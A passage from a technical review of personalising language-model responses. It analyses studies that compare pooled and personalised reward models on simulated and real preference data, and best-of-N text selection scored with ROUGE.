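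The scores of the weaker questioners fit this explanation. The prompted model is instructed to summarise what it learned, so its profile probably covers little beyond the five criteria it asked about, which are 17% to 25% of a list of 20 to 30. If naming criteria accounted for most of the distance to the oracle response, the prompted model should score in that range, and its scores run from 18 to 31. The match could be a coincidence, but the explanation would also show why answers from the actual user helped so much less than a mean profile that covers every criterion.

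Results from PrefDisco suggest the same. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 question users without a list of criteria, and it scored −26.9 on MedQA. The much smaller Llama model scored 22.3 when it had a list to choose from and GPT-4.1 wrote the response. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the number of questions and the make-up of the profiles, so the list may account for only some of the difference.

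The limits worked out earlier for MedQA imply that the population-average response had a raw score of at least 4.3 out of 5. Unless the judge was very lenient, a response that addressed the right criteria at the wrong levels would have scored lower, so the mean levels must have suited most of the users who cared about each criterion.

A plausible reason for such agreement is that people tend to mention a criterion when they want a lot of it. Someone who would enjoy chess analogies lists them at level 5, while someone who finds them pointless may not list them at all. If the mean covers only people who state a level, it will be high and will suit nearly everyone whose response the judge grades on that criterion. CAPE could improve on the average for the exceptions, such as the user who wanted conversational tone at level 1.

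By the same reasoning, the generic response scored at least 2.5 on MedQA, so it must have addressed many of the criteria anyway. Leaving out at most about four in ten of the criteria users cared about would be enough to explain the average's whole lead. Giving GPT-4.1 the list of criteria without levels would be a simple way to check this.

This doesn't undermine CAPE's lead over the population average, since both methods give GPT-4.1 a list of criteria. But it does affect how to interpret a score of 75, because a developer might get the population-average response's advantage over the generic response with less work, by finding out which topics users care about without measuring how much of each they want.

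The scoring also misses some possible drawbacks of a long list. The judge grades only the criteria in the user's own profile, so a response can cover 20 other things without losing marks, unless the user asked for brevity or something similar. A real reader might find such a response cluttered.

### Averages for problems the system has not seen

Bose and colleagues do not explain how they obtained mean preferences for the test problems, which were new to the system. They may have averaged each criterion over the training problems in which it appeared, or over the 50 users of the test problem itself.

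The choice of which means to use matters because preferences change with the task. Means from the training problems might not fit a new problem, so the average would be a weaker baseline than a developer could build with a fresh survey. Means from the test problem's users would be more accurate, but a developer would need to survey people about every new problem to get them.

Each mean would also be calculated from few people. If 50 users each care about three of 25 criteria, only six people on average have a preference on any one criterion. Including the user under test would then slightly favour the population average. If that user wants level 5 and the other five average level 3, the mean rises from 3 to 3.3.

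Bose and colleagues also removed every criterion that appeared in at least 10% of tasks, because they wanted to test preferences specific to each task. They dropped any criterion that three or fewer users cared about, because that was too few for reliable statistics.

The first change removes the criteria that ordinary assistants probably handle best, such as general ones about clarity and detail. This would lower the generic response's score and make every method that receives a list of criteria look better. It also puts GRPO at a disadvantage, because its fixed questions depend on criteria that recur. Restoring the common criteria could widen or narrow CAPE's lead over the average. They would give CAPE more data for learning correlations, and a taste for detail or jargon may predict many other preferences. But if most people agree on them, CAPE would have less room to improve on the average.

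Dropping the rare criteria helps both CAPE and the population average, because both do worst on preferences that almost nobody shares, where there are few other people to learn from. It also removes unusual preferences from users' profiles in this test, so a response that ignores them isn't penalised.

### How far the correlations would carry over

CAPE was tested on new problems, but some of the test users may also have appeared in training. If the 50 users for each problem came from PrefDisco's pool of 100 personas, most of the users in the test problems also appeared in the training problems. CAPE is not given users' identities, so it cannot look up their earlier profiles, but it would have learned its correlations from many of the same users. Testing CAPE on personas excluded from training would show whether it works as well for new users.

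The correlations come from profiles that language models wrote. A model prompted to invent a casual, sociable person may well give them a taste for humour, storytelling and everyday examples together. Real people's preferences are probably less strongly correlated. CAPE also seems to have learned from little data. A user with three preferences provides only three pairs of criteria, so 50 users provide 150 pairs, while 25 criteria can form 300 different pairs. Unless the training profiles contained much more than this, the correlations must have been strong for CAPE to gain anything from them. The earlier theory showed that a system that assumes a correlation more than twice as strong as the real one does worse than the population average.

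Real users would also give less reliable answers. When the system asks about a preference, the simulated users report the level in their profile, though they occasionally add preferences of their own. The violin maker, for example, rated error prevention at 5 although his profile does not include it. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may be noisy or inconsistent and may change over time. CAPE could allow for this by giving each answer less weight, but then it would need more than five questions to gain the same five points.

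## Recorded choices between responses: pooled and personalised reward models

CAPE's simulated users answered from complete profiles. Real people rarely supply a profile, but many have compared two responses and picked one, and some datasets record who made each pick. Researchers use these records to test personalised reward models. They set aside some of each user's choices, train on the rest, and count how often the model scores the user's chosen response higher in the pairs they set aside. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the baseline is the pooled reward model.

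Many studies split users into two groups, seen and unseen. Seen users contribute some of their choices to the training data, and the test uses the rest. Unseen users contribute nothing to training, so the model gets only a few of their choices before predicting the others. These tests involve no population-average or oracle response, because the records contain no preference profiles.

### How much users disagree

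Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. In Reddit TL;DR, real people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the study used the five annotators who had made the most choices. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The third dataset comes from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which used existing reward models as stand-ins for people. Dong and colleagues treated eight of these models as eight users.

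| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | Share of a user's choices that match the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The last column gives the range across users. In P-SOUPS, the majority vote predicts each user's choices little better than chance, because the designers gave the users opposing preferences. In PersonalLLM, only one or two of the eight users disagree with the majority on most contested pairs. But a system that followed the majority would correctly predict one user's choice on only 33% of pairs.

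### Room for personalisation

Personalisation can improve on the pooled model's accuracy only up to the consistency of each user's own choices, since no model can reliably predict choices that a person would not repeat. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the limit for them is 100%. With the most training data, the pooled model was right 49% of the time on P-SOUPS and 74% on PersonalLLM, so personalisation could improve accuracy by up to 51 and 26 percentage points.

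The consistency of the TL;DR annotators is unknown, but Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 90%. The pooled model reached 64%, so the room for improvement could be as large as 26 points, the same as on PersonalLLM. But the majority vote matches 81% to 87% of these annotators' choices. Most of the gap therefore comes from the pooled model's failure to predict judgements that the annotators share, and a better pooled model could close that part. Measured from the majority vote, the room for improvement is only 3 to 9 points. This comparison is also rough, because each annotator's own vote presumably counts towards the majority.

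The rate at which people repeat their own choices understates the upper limit on how accurately a model could predict them. Suppose a person picks their favourite of two summaries 90% of the time. If they judged the same pair twice, they would give the same answer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always predicted the favourite would match their choice 90% of the time.

### Which methods fell below the pooled model

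Two of the eight methods do not personalise. One is the pooled model, and the other is a reward model that had already been trained on other data and received no further training. The remaining six work as follows:

- Individual reward models learn from one user's choices alone.
- The conditional model puts the user's ID in front of the prompt.
- Personalized RM learns a list of numbers for each user. Its training mixes predictions for that user with predictions for an anonymous one, which has an effect similar to partial pooling.
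- VPL (Variational Preference Learning) compresses a user's choices into a short code, which a shared reward model takes as an extra input.
- GPO (Group Preference Optimization) trains an additional network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples.
- Retrieval finds the three most relevant past choices by the user and asks a language model to predict the next one.

The table shows accuracy in percent at three training sizes. Dong and colleagues do not make clear whether these sizes are per user.

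| Method | PersonalLLM (1,000 / 10,000 / 100,000) | TL;DR (1,000 / 10,000 / 35,000) | P-SOUPS (1,000 / 10,000 / 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62 / 62 / 62 | 65 / 65 / 65 | 51 / 51 / 51 |
| Pooled | 68 / 73 / 74 | 59 / 60 / 64 | 50 / 50 / 49 |
| Individual | 74 / 81 / 86 | 56 / 61 / 62 | 74 / 79 / 80 |
| Conditional | 71 / 72 / 72 | 59 / 59 / 61 | 51 / 50 / 50 |
| Personalized RM | 74 / 82 / 88 | 57 / 66 / 68 | 55 / 83 / 86 |
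| VPL | 68 / 72 / 74 | 60 / 63 / 64 | 57 / 54 / 62 |
| GPO | 72 / 75 / 81 | 50 / 59 / 59 | 49 / 50 / 51 |
| Retrieval | 50 / 49 / 51 | 48 / 49 / 49 | 50 / 50 / 48 |

The six personalised methods produced 54 results, and 19 of them were lower than the pooled model's. Eleven of these were on TL;DR, six on PersonalLLM and two on P-SOUPS. Six of the 19 were lower by one point, and the published table has no margins of error, so those six differences may be noise.

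On TL;DR, GPO and retrieval scored below the pooled model with 1,000, 10,000 and 35,000 training examples. Individual models and Personalized RM also scored below it with 1,000. Individual models were one point ahead with 10,000 but two points behind with 35,000. Only Personalized RM beat the pooled model with 35,000. The conditional model scored below the pooled model only at the two larger sizes.

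On PersonalLLM, retrieval scored below the pooled model at every size. The conditional model also scored below it at the two larger sizes, as did VPL at 10,000. On P-SOUPS, only GPO at 1,000 and retrieval at 50,000 fell below the pooled model, each by one point. Dong and colleagues attribute retrieval's poor results to the small language model it used, which had 7 billion parameters.

The reward model with no further training scored 65% on TL;DR, higher than the pooled model at any size. Only Personalized RM with at least 10,000 examples did better. For these annotators, a reward model trained on other data therefore did about as well as most of the methods trained on their own choices.

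Personalisation made the greatest difference on P-SOUPS, where the pooled model stayed at chance however much data it had because the users' opposing choices cancelled out. With the most data, Personalized RM beat individual models by six points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR and by two on PersonalLLM. With 1,000 examples on P-SOUPS, however, it scored 19 points below the individual models. In theory, learning from other people should help most when data are scarce, but data from users with opposite tastes may have been of little use.

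### Minorities and new users

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each of the eight PersonalLLM users. The pooled model correctly predicted between 73% and 86% of choices for six of them, but only 58% for the seventh and 35% for the eighth, who usually disagreed with the majority. Personalized RM raised accuracy to 88% for the seventh user and 57% for the eighth, and from 73% to 95% for the sixth. These three users account for nearly four-fifths of its total gain over the pooled model, while accuracy for the fifth user did not improve.

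For the eighth user, the individual model was more accurate than Personalized RM, at 71%. For the second and third users, individual models were less accurate than the pooled model, by two and five points. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's for all eight users when rounded to the nearest percent, which suggests that its predictions did not depend on who the user was.

In a separate test on PersonalLLM, each method received 30, 100 or 300 choices from a new user. The pooled model was right 74% of the time. Training it further on the new user's choices lowered this to 71–73%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%. GPO reached 83% with 30 choices and 85% with 100, matching individual models trained on the full dataset.

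GPO's result for new users (cold start) is encouraging, but those users were simulated and never contradicted themselves. On data from the real TL;DR annotators, GPO never beat the pooled model.

### The cost in safety and reasoning

Training on one user's choices can make a reward model worse at recognising good answers in general. Dong and colleagues trained the reward model described above on each dataset, then tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons between responses. Before this training, the model scored 92% on safety, 84% on reasoning and 96% on ordinary chat. The table shows the change in percentage points after training.

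| Training data | Safety, pooled | Safety, individual | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, individual | Chat, pooled | Chat, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | −5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| PersonalLLM | −9 | −4 | −9 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| P-SOUPS | −22 | −10 | −26 | −7 | −31 | −20 |

Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax and report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. In the published scores for individual models, however, the 20-point decline is in chat, while safety fell by up to 10 points and reasoning by up to 7.

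The pooled model also lost more general ability than the individual models in every comparison, so personalisation cannot be the whole cause. The losses were largest on P-SOUPS, where pooled training combined choices that contradict each other. Training on a narrow dataset may have weakened the model's earlier abilities, and contradictory data may have made this worse. A developer who personalises a reward model should therefore check its general abilities afterwards, but keeping one pooled model does not avoid the problem.

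### Five ways to represent a user

Several other personalised reward models have results on real people's choices. They differ mainly in how they represent a user:

- LoRe, described earlier, gives each user weights on shared features.
- PReF, the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also uses weights on shared features. It keeps the weights small unless the data support larger ones.
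- VPL represents a user by the code described above.
- PAL (Pluralistic Alignment) gives each user an ideal point, made by mixing a few typical ones, and rates a response by its distance from that point.
- SynthesizeMe describes the user in words.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the last method works. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, and the method keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices. The language model then turns these into a short persona, such as someone who likes structured answers with several viewpoints. Finally, the method selects a few of the user's past choices as examples. A developer can give the persona and examples to a language model that acts as a judge, or include them when training a reward model.

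### Margins on real people's choices

Three studies compare these methods with a pooled model on real people's choices. They use TL;DR and two datasets of chatbot conversations, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

The most recent study, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), introduced a method called VRF and retrained the older methods on the same base model, Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives each method's lead over the pooled model in percentage points, averaged over seen and unseen users where a study had both. The figures from Ryan and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two models on which they tested VPL and PAL.

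| Study and dataset | Pooled accuracy | VPL | PAL | LoRe | PReF | SynthesizeMe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR, 100 choices per seen user | 60.0 | +2.9 | +4.5 | +5.6 | – | – | – |
| Bose and colleagues, TL;DR, 150 choices | 63.7 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +2.8 | – | – | – |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 62.5 | −1.1 | +2.4 | +8.5 | – | – | – |
| VRF paper, TL;DR, 150 choices | 60.9 | −3.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | below +2.0 | – | +2.0 |
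| VRF paper, PRISM | 60.1 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.1 | below +1.7 | – | +1.7 |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 68.3 | −13.4 | −11.6 | – | – | +1.4 | – |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 64.3 | −6.1 | −10.1 | – | – | −1.6 | – |

PReF's entries are upper limits, inferred from the fact that VRF scored higher than every other method. The VRF paper also left PReF out of its tests with few examples on PRISM because PReF's performance was unstable.

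The results for LoRe on PRISM conflict. In the LoRe paper, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe and 62.5% for the pooled model, although the average user supplied fewer than four training examples. LoRe scored the same for seen and unseen users. In the VRF paper's rerun, LoRe lost its advantage over the pooled model, even though users supplied about nine choices each.

Bose and colleagues kept a large pre-trained reward model fixed and trained a linear layer on top of it, while the rerun trained all the weights of a much smaller model. The two studies also constructed the pairs differently. It is unclear which of these changes removed LoRe's advantage, but a gain that depends on such details is weak evidence that LoRe will help elsewhere.

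The older personalised methods did worse in a test by Ryan and colleagues, where VPL, PAL and GPO all scored below the pooled model on both datasets at every model size tested. The test should have been hard for a pooled model, because they kept only pairs on which five language-model judges often disagreed. However, they trained the pooled model on the full datasets, including data they had filtered out for the personalised methods, so the comparison does not show how the methods would rank with equal data. The extra data is still a realistic advantage, because a developer who has many people's choices can train a pooled model on all of them.

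SynthesizeMe's effect on a trained reward model was too small to distinguish from chance. Across two datasets and three model sizes, its persona-based versions beat the pooled model in three of six settings, with every gain within the margin of error.

SynthesizeMe, which uses a person's history, helped more when a language model judged the responses without further training. For the largest Llama model on Chatbot Arena, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%. But the pooled reward model, built on the same language model and trained on everybody's choices, reached 71.5%.

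Leads of about two points could mean that users differ little, that the methods detect their differences poorly, or that people choose inconsistently. A larger model does not seem to help much, since increasing VRF's base model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points. Asking participants to judge some pairs twice would help separate these explanations.

Another useful control would be to give every user the population's mean weights on the shared features. The main comparisons in the LoRe and VRF papers omit this control, so part of a factorised model's lead may come from a better population average rather than from personalisation.

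### Margins on simulated choices

The leads can be much larger on simulated users. Zollo and colleagues create each PersonalLLM user by drawing random weights for ten reward models and adding up the models' weighted scores. The parameter α controls how concentrated the weights are. At α = 0.001, each user's scores nearly match those of a single model, while higher values make users more alike.

In the LoRe paper, Bose and colleagues report that LoRe beat the pooled model by 7.4 points at α = 0.001 and by 2.8 points at α = 0.1. VPL and PAL were within a point of the pooled model at α = 0.001 and slightly below it at α = 0.1.

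The simulation suits LoRe particularly well because each simulated user has non-negative weights that add up to 1 on a shared set of scores, which is the form LoRe assumes. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully, and they offer the dataset for developing methods.

Even with this advantage, all four older methods did worse overall than the pooled model at every level of diversity in the VRF paper's rerun. Its results at α = 0.001 show how much the number of choices can matter.

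| Method | Accuracy for seen users, with 45 choices | Accuracy for unseen users, with 9 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

PReF scored 4.1 points higher than the pooled model for seen users and 9.4 points lower for unseen users. Theory predicts this pattern when a method relies too heavily on a few choices, but seen users also had an advantage because their data helped shape the shared features.

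The pooled model scores about 90% even though the users are very diverse. One reason is that each pair contains the responses the user rates highest and lowest out of eight. A response that one reward model rates very poorly may have faults that the others penalise too. Users would probably disagree more when choosing between two good responses.

### What uncertainty estimates add

VRF represents a user's preferences as a range of possibilities. It turns each past choice into an estimate of what the user likes, with a variance that shows how reliable the estimate is, and then gives reliable estimates more weight. If one choice suggests a value of 4 with variance 1 and another suggests 1 with variance 4, the combined estimate is

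(4/1 + 1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 3.4

The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, lower than that of either choice alone. VRF compares this estimate with a set of preference styles learned from all users and weights the closer styles more heavily for that user.

It also makes less confident predictions when those styles disagree about a pair. Let m be the weighted average lead of one response over the other, and s² the variance of that lead across the styles. The predicted probability that the user picks the first response is

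P = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

With m = 2, the probability falls from 0.88 when there is no disagreement to 0.78 when s² = 4. This adjustment never changes which response the model predicts, because it doesn't change the sign of m. It affects accuracy through training, where pairs on which the styles disagree have less influence.

When the VRF paper replaced this formula with the ordinary Bradley-Terry one, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. On TL;DR, it fell from 62.9% to 61.1%, about level with the pooled model.

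VRF's lead over PAL, the next-best method for unseen PRISM users, was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when only one choice from each user was available. Even that lead means getting only about one more pair right in every 50. The pattern fits the theory that careful weighting matters most when there is little evidence.

The uncertainty estimates did more to improve VRF's predicted probabilities. Calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On PRISM, it was 8.4 points for the pooled model and 2.7 for VRF. On TL;DR, with 100 choices per seen user, it was 13.5 points for the pooled model and 7.6 for VRF, but with 150 choices VRF was slightly worse. Good calibration could help determine when a system has too little information to depart from the average response, though the VRF paper did not test this.

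### Personal criteria that most people share

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to isolate what a general reward model misses. They generated pairs of answers instead of using recorded choices. They took questions from real users, with a list of what each user wanted the answer to cover, and had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that follows the list and one that deliberately avoids it. Human annotators checked the benchmark's 2,830 pairs.

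Without information about the user, no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three domains. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and personal development, and 75.5% on society and culture. When Gemini received the user's list of criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge once those criteria are known.

Ma and colleagues explain that a reward model without the user's profile can score above 50% because personal criteria overlap with what most people want. In one example, a user had a problem at work and wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The response that followed the user's list of criteria encouraged a constructive conversation, while the other concentrated on technical matters. A general reward model could score the first response higher because it is ordinary good advice.

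The overlap may not explain all of the accuracy above chance. Annotators also rated the rejected answers lower for general quality. On society and culture, for example, the average helpfulness rating was 4.30 out of 5 for rejected answers and 4.97 for chosen ones. Simple classifiers using only features of writing style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words, were right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone cannot solve the test, but several reward models had scores close to that range.

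Profiles were also hard to use. Adding the user's raw history to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from the history and gave those predictions to the reward model. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile, but accuracy remained far below the level reached with the true list of criteria.

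They also adapted VPL, PAL, GPO and SynthesizeMe to the benchmark, which has only one question per user. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, a standard Bradley-Terry model beat all four in every domain. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL and GPO beat the standard model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society, partly because the standard model did much worse with the larger base than with the smaller one.

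### From predicted choices to responses

A reward model that orders more pairs of responses correctly can still choose a worse response. Suppose a user ranks five candidates A, B, C, D and E, from best to worst. A personalised model ranks them E, A, B, C, D, and a pooled model ranks them A, E, D, C, B. The personalised model orders six of the ten pairs correctly and the pooled model only four. But if the assistant gives the user the top-ranked response, the personalised model selects E, the user's least favourite, while the pooled model selects A, the user's favourite.

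Real rankings are rarely so extreme, but errors about the top-scoring response matter much more to the user than errors elsewhere. Accuracy also weights a near-tie the same as a choice between a helpful response and a useless one, so a method could improve its accuracy by predicting trivial preferences without benefiting the user.

The recorded responses may also differ from those a personalised assistant would write. In most of these datasets, they came from models that had no information about the user. The therapist in the earlier example might have had to choose between two lay explanations of back pain, and predicting that choice would not show whether a system could write the clinical answer the therapist wanted. When developers use a reward model to train an assistant, they also push the assistant towards responses unlike those in the data, and the reward model's scores are less reliable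 for such responses. Ma and colleagues found only a weak link between reward models' accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the responses those models selected.

A lead in accuracy cannot be converted into percent of oracle, because a record of choices contains no generic or oracle response to score.

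## Recorded writing: selecting text for individual authors

A record of choices shows which of two texts a person preferred, but not what they would have liked best. People's own writing gives researchers a text to compare the model's output with. They can take a scientist's abstract, hide the title, and have a language model write N candidate titles. A reward model, either pooled or one that learns about the individual, then selects one of them. This is called best-of-N selection. The researchers then compare the selected title with the one the scientist wrote.

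The design assumes that people want texts like the ones they write. This is reasonable when an assistant drafts something in the user's name, but less reasonable when it answers questions. A physical therapist who writes plainly for patients, for example, may still want clinical terms from the assistant.

### Measuring resemblance

Most of these studies measure resemblance with ROUGE, which counts the words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. A common version doubles either count and divides it by the combined word count of the two texts, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

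Suppose the person's own headline was "Simple exercises that ease lower back pain".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ease back pain with simple exercises | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Simple exercises that cause lower back pain | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| How to soothe a sore spine | 0 | 0 |

ROUGE gives the highest score to the headline with the opposite meaning and zero to a sensible paraphrase. It also compares each candidate with only one text, although the person might have been happy with many others.

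Which candidate scores best also depends on the measure. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, generated 64 candidates per prompt on nine datasets and compared ROUGE-L with BLEU, which counts matching phrases as well as words. The two measures gave the same candidate the top score for only 12% to 37% of prompts, depending on the dataset. A small gain in ROUGE is therefore weak evidence that the author would prefer the text.

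### Five writing tasks

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) studied news headlines, scholarly titles, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. They used the people with the longest histories, 30 each for headlines and titles and 20 each for the rest. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote up to 30 candidate texts per prompt. Its instructions included a few of the person's earlier texts, so even a randomly selected candidate was somewhat personalised.

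Zhang and He trained a pooled reward model and an individual one for each person, all to predict the average of a candidate's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores. For comparison, they also selected candidates at random and with an oracle, which picks the candidate with the highest actual score.

Unlike the oracle response described earlier, oracle selection uses the text the person went on to write, so it benefits from chance word matches that knowledge of the person's preferences could not predict. The starting point also differs, because random selection here gives a personalised text rather than a generic response. The study had no population-average response.

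On product reviews, the individual models had a slightly higher average correlation with the true scores than the pooled model (0.43 against 0.40), but they selected worse reviews. For five users (25%), the correlation was below 0.1 because their individual models gave nearly the same score to every candidate. Zhang and He call this user-level collapse, and it did not happen for any user with the pooled model.

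However, collapse alone cannot explain the result. If the benefit of selection is proportional to the correlation, as the theory assumes, the higher average should still have produced better selections. A likely explanation is that these correlations also include differences between prompts. A model can achieve a high correlation by recognising products whose candidate reviews all score well, but that does not help it choose between candidates for the same product.

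On scholarly titles, the pooled model did no better than random selection. For 46% of prompts, its scores correlated negatively with the true scores, so it tended to favour the worse candidates. Zhang and He call this query-level reward hacking, but a model that assigned scores at random would produce negative correlations about half the time. The 46% may therefore reflect only that the model had learned very little about titles. The evidence of harm is clearer on headlines, where the pooled model selected worse texts than random selection did in two further tests with other generators.

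### A formula for the benefit of selection

Zhang and He combine these failures in a formula for the average score of the selected text:

score ≈ μ + (1 − α) × [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] × σc√(ln N)

Here μ is the average score of a randomly selected candidate, and σ measures how much candidates' scores vary. The constant c comes from fitting the oracle results. The collapse rate α is the share of users whose correlation is below 0.1, and β is the share of the other users' prompts that have a negative correlation. ρ₊ is the average correlation on prompts where the correlation is positive, and ρ₋ is the average on prompts where it is negative.

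The last part, σc√(ln N), is what oracle selection would gain. The part before it is therefore the share of the oracle gain that a reward model achieves. For product reviews, the published measurements give:

- Pooled model: (1 − 0) × [0.96 × 0.486 − 0.04 × 0.122] = 0.46
- Individual models: (1 − 0.25) × [0.81 × 0.324 − 0.19 × 0.254] = 0.16

If random selection scored 0.25 and oracle selection 0.35, the pooled model would score about 0.30 and the individual models about 0.27. Without any collapse, the individual models' share of the gap between random and oracle selection would rise only to 0.21, so their weaker correlations within prompts account for most of the difference between them and the pooled model.

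The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 5 candidates to 30 increases the oracle gain by about 45%. Doubling the gain achieved with 30 candidates would take 810,000 candidates (30⁴).

The table gives the measured failure rates for all five tasks and the shares calculated with the formula. Each cell lists the pooled model first, then the individual models.

| Task | Collapsed users | Prompts with negative correlation | Share of oracle gain |
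|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 33% / 20% | 45% / 33% | 2% / 9% |
| Scholarly titles | 17% / 7% | 46% / 37% | 4% / 9% |
| Abstracts | 0% / 0% | 37% / 17% | 11% / 36% |
| Reddit posts | 5% / 25% | 24% / 20% | 38% / 22% |
| Product reviews | 0% / 25% | 4% / 19% | 46% / 16% |

Zhang and He describe a trade-off in which the pooled model is stable and the individual models capture personal taste. Their measurements fit this for Reddit posts and product reviews, but on headlines and titles the pooled model collapsed for more users than the individual models did. The individual models did better on three of the five tasks.

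The pooled reward model's advantage on product reviews also depended on the generator's input. When Zhang and He gave the generator a written description of the user's style, with or without examples, the individual models beat the pooled one on all five tasks. The pooled model was also trained with a different loss function from the individual models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

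The formula's values differed from the observed scores by 2.9% on average. The error is larger relative to the gain from selection, which is only a small part of the score. On a score of 0.40, for example, the error would be about 0.012, nearly a quarter of a gain of 0.05. Zhang and He also measured the correlations on the same held-out data they used to test selection. The formula is useful for diagnosing why a reward model selects badly, but these tests do not show that it can forecast results on new prompts.

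### Learning which scores are hard to predict

Collapse mostly affected people whose candidates all had similar ROUGE scores. On headlines, individual models collapsed for five of the 15 people whose scores varied least and for one of the other 15. When all of a person's candidates score about the same, a model can keep its training error low by predicting that score every time.

Zhang and He's remedy is to have the model predict a variance v along with each score. If ŷ is the predicted score and y the true one, training minimises

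½ log v + (y − ŷ)² / (2v)

A large v reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with v, so the model cannot avoid penalties by assigning a large v to every score. The variance also controls how strongly an example changes the model, because the pull on the prediction is (y − ŷ)/v. If the model predicts 0.3 and the true score is 0.5, the pull is 20 when v is 0.01 and 5 when v is 0.04. Examples that the model cannot predict well therefore have less influence, which should keep it from fitting noise.

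Zhang and He added a term that trains the model to put good candidates in the right order. They select candidates using only the predicted score. When they tried using the variance to avoid uncertain candidates, the results did not improve.

| Training method, headlines | ROUGE with 30 candidates |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.129 |
| Squared error | 0.139 |
| Squared error and ordering | 0.139 |
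| Variance | 0.156 |
| Variance and ordering | 0.179 |
| Oracle selection | 0.230 |

With both changes, no user's model collapsed on any task, and the average share of prompts with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%. Zhang and He report that the method closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and oracle selection. That range is based on published scores for the generators that used a description of the user's style. With the main generator, the method closed about 49% of the gap on headlines and, calculated with the formula, about 31% on titles.

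Some of the improvement remained when the measure was similarity in meaning instead of ROUGE. On headlines, the method closed about half of the gap by this measure, while individual models without the variance did slightly worse than random selection.

It is less clear that the improvement came from personalisation, because Zhang and He did not train a pooled model to predict variances, and such a model might have improved just as much. Individual models also need a lot of data. When Zhang and He trained on half of each person's data, the gain on headlines fell by about three-quarters, and with a tenth of the data it almost disappeared. These people had unusually long histories to begin with, so the method does not help with a cold start, as Zhang and He acknowledge.

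### Giving a user someone else's parameters

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model had learned about a particular person by replacing that person's fitted parameters with another user's. They did this for texts that explain why a product or business would suit someone, with data from Amazon, Yelp and Google.

Each user's comparisons between candidate texts came from up to eight of their past interactions. In each comparison, the candidate closer to the reference was treated as the preferred one. LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL, which represent users by weights, codes or ideal points, were fitted to these comparisons, while GPO received them as examples. Each method then selected one of 64 candidates for a new item.

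Giving users someone else's parameters or examples changed the result by at most 0.0008 ROUGE-L for any trained method. That is about 1% of the gap on Amazon between VPL, whose selections scored 0.263, and SynthesizeMe, which selected almost at random and scored 0.196. GPO scored highest on all three datasets, but the swap made no meaningful difference to its selections either.

If a gain remains when a user's parameters are swapped for a stranger's, it is not evidence of personalisation, because the system did not need to know who the user was. Suppose that random selection scores 0.20 and selection with the user's own parameters scores 0.26. If a stranger's parameters also score 0.26, the whole gain comes from judgements that apply to both users, such as recognising a fluent explanation of the right length. If they score 0.22, then 0.04 of the 0.06 gain depends on using the right user's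 parameters.

A drop after the swap would show that the parameters contain information about the user, but not that the method is more accurate than the population average. In the earlier example of estimating one preference, one answer from the user gave an error of 4, against 1 for the population mean. An answer from a stranger would give an error of 6, so the swap would make the estimate worse even though the mean has a lower error than either answer. A full test therefore also needs the control suggested earlier, which gives every user the population's mean parameters.

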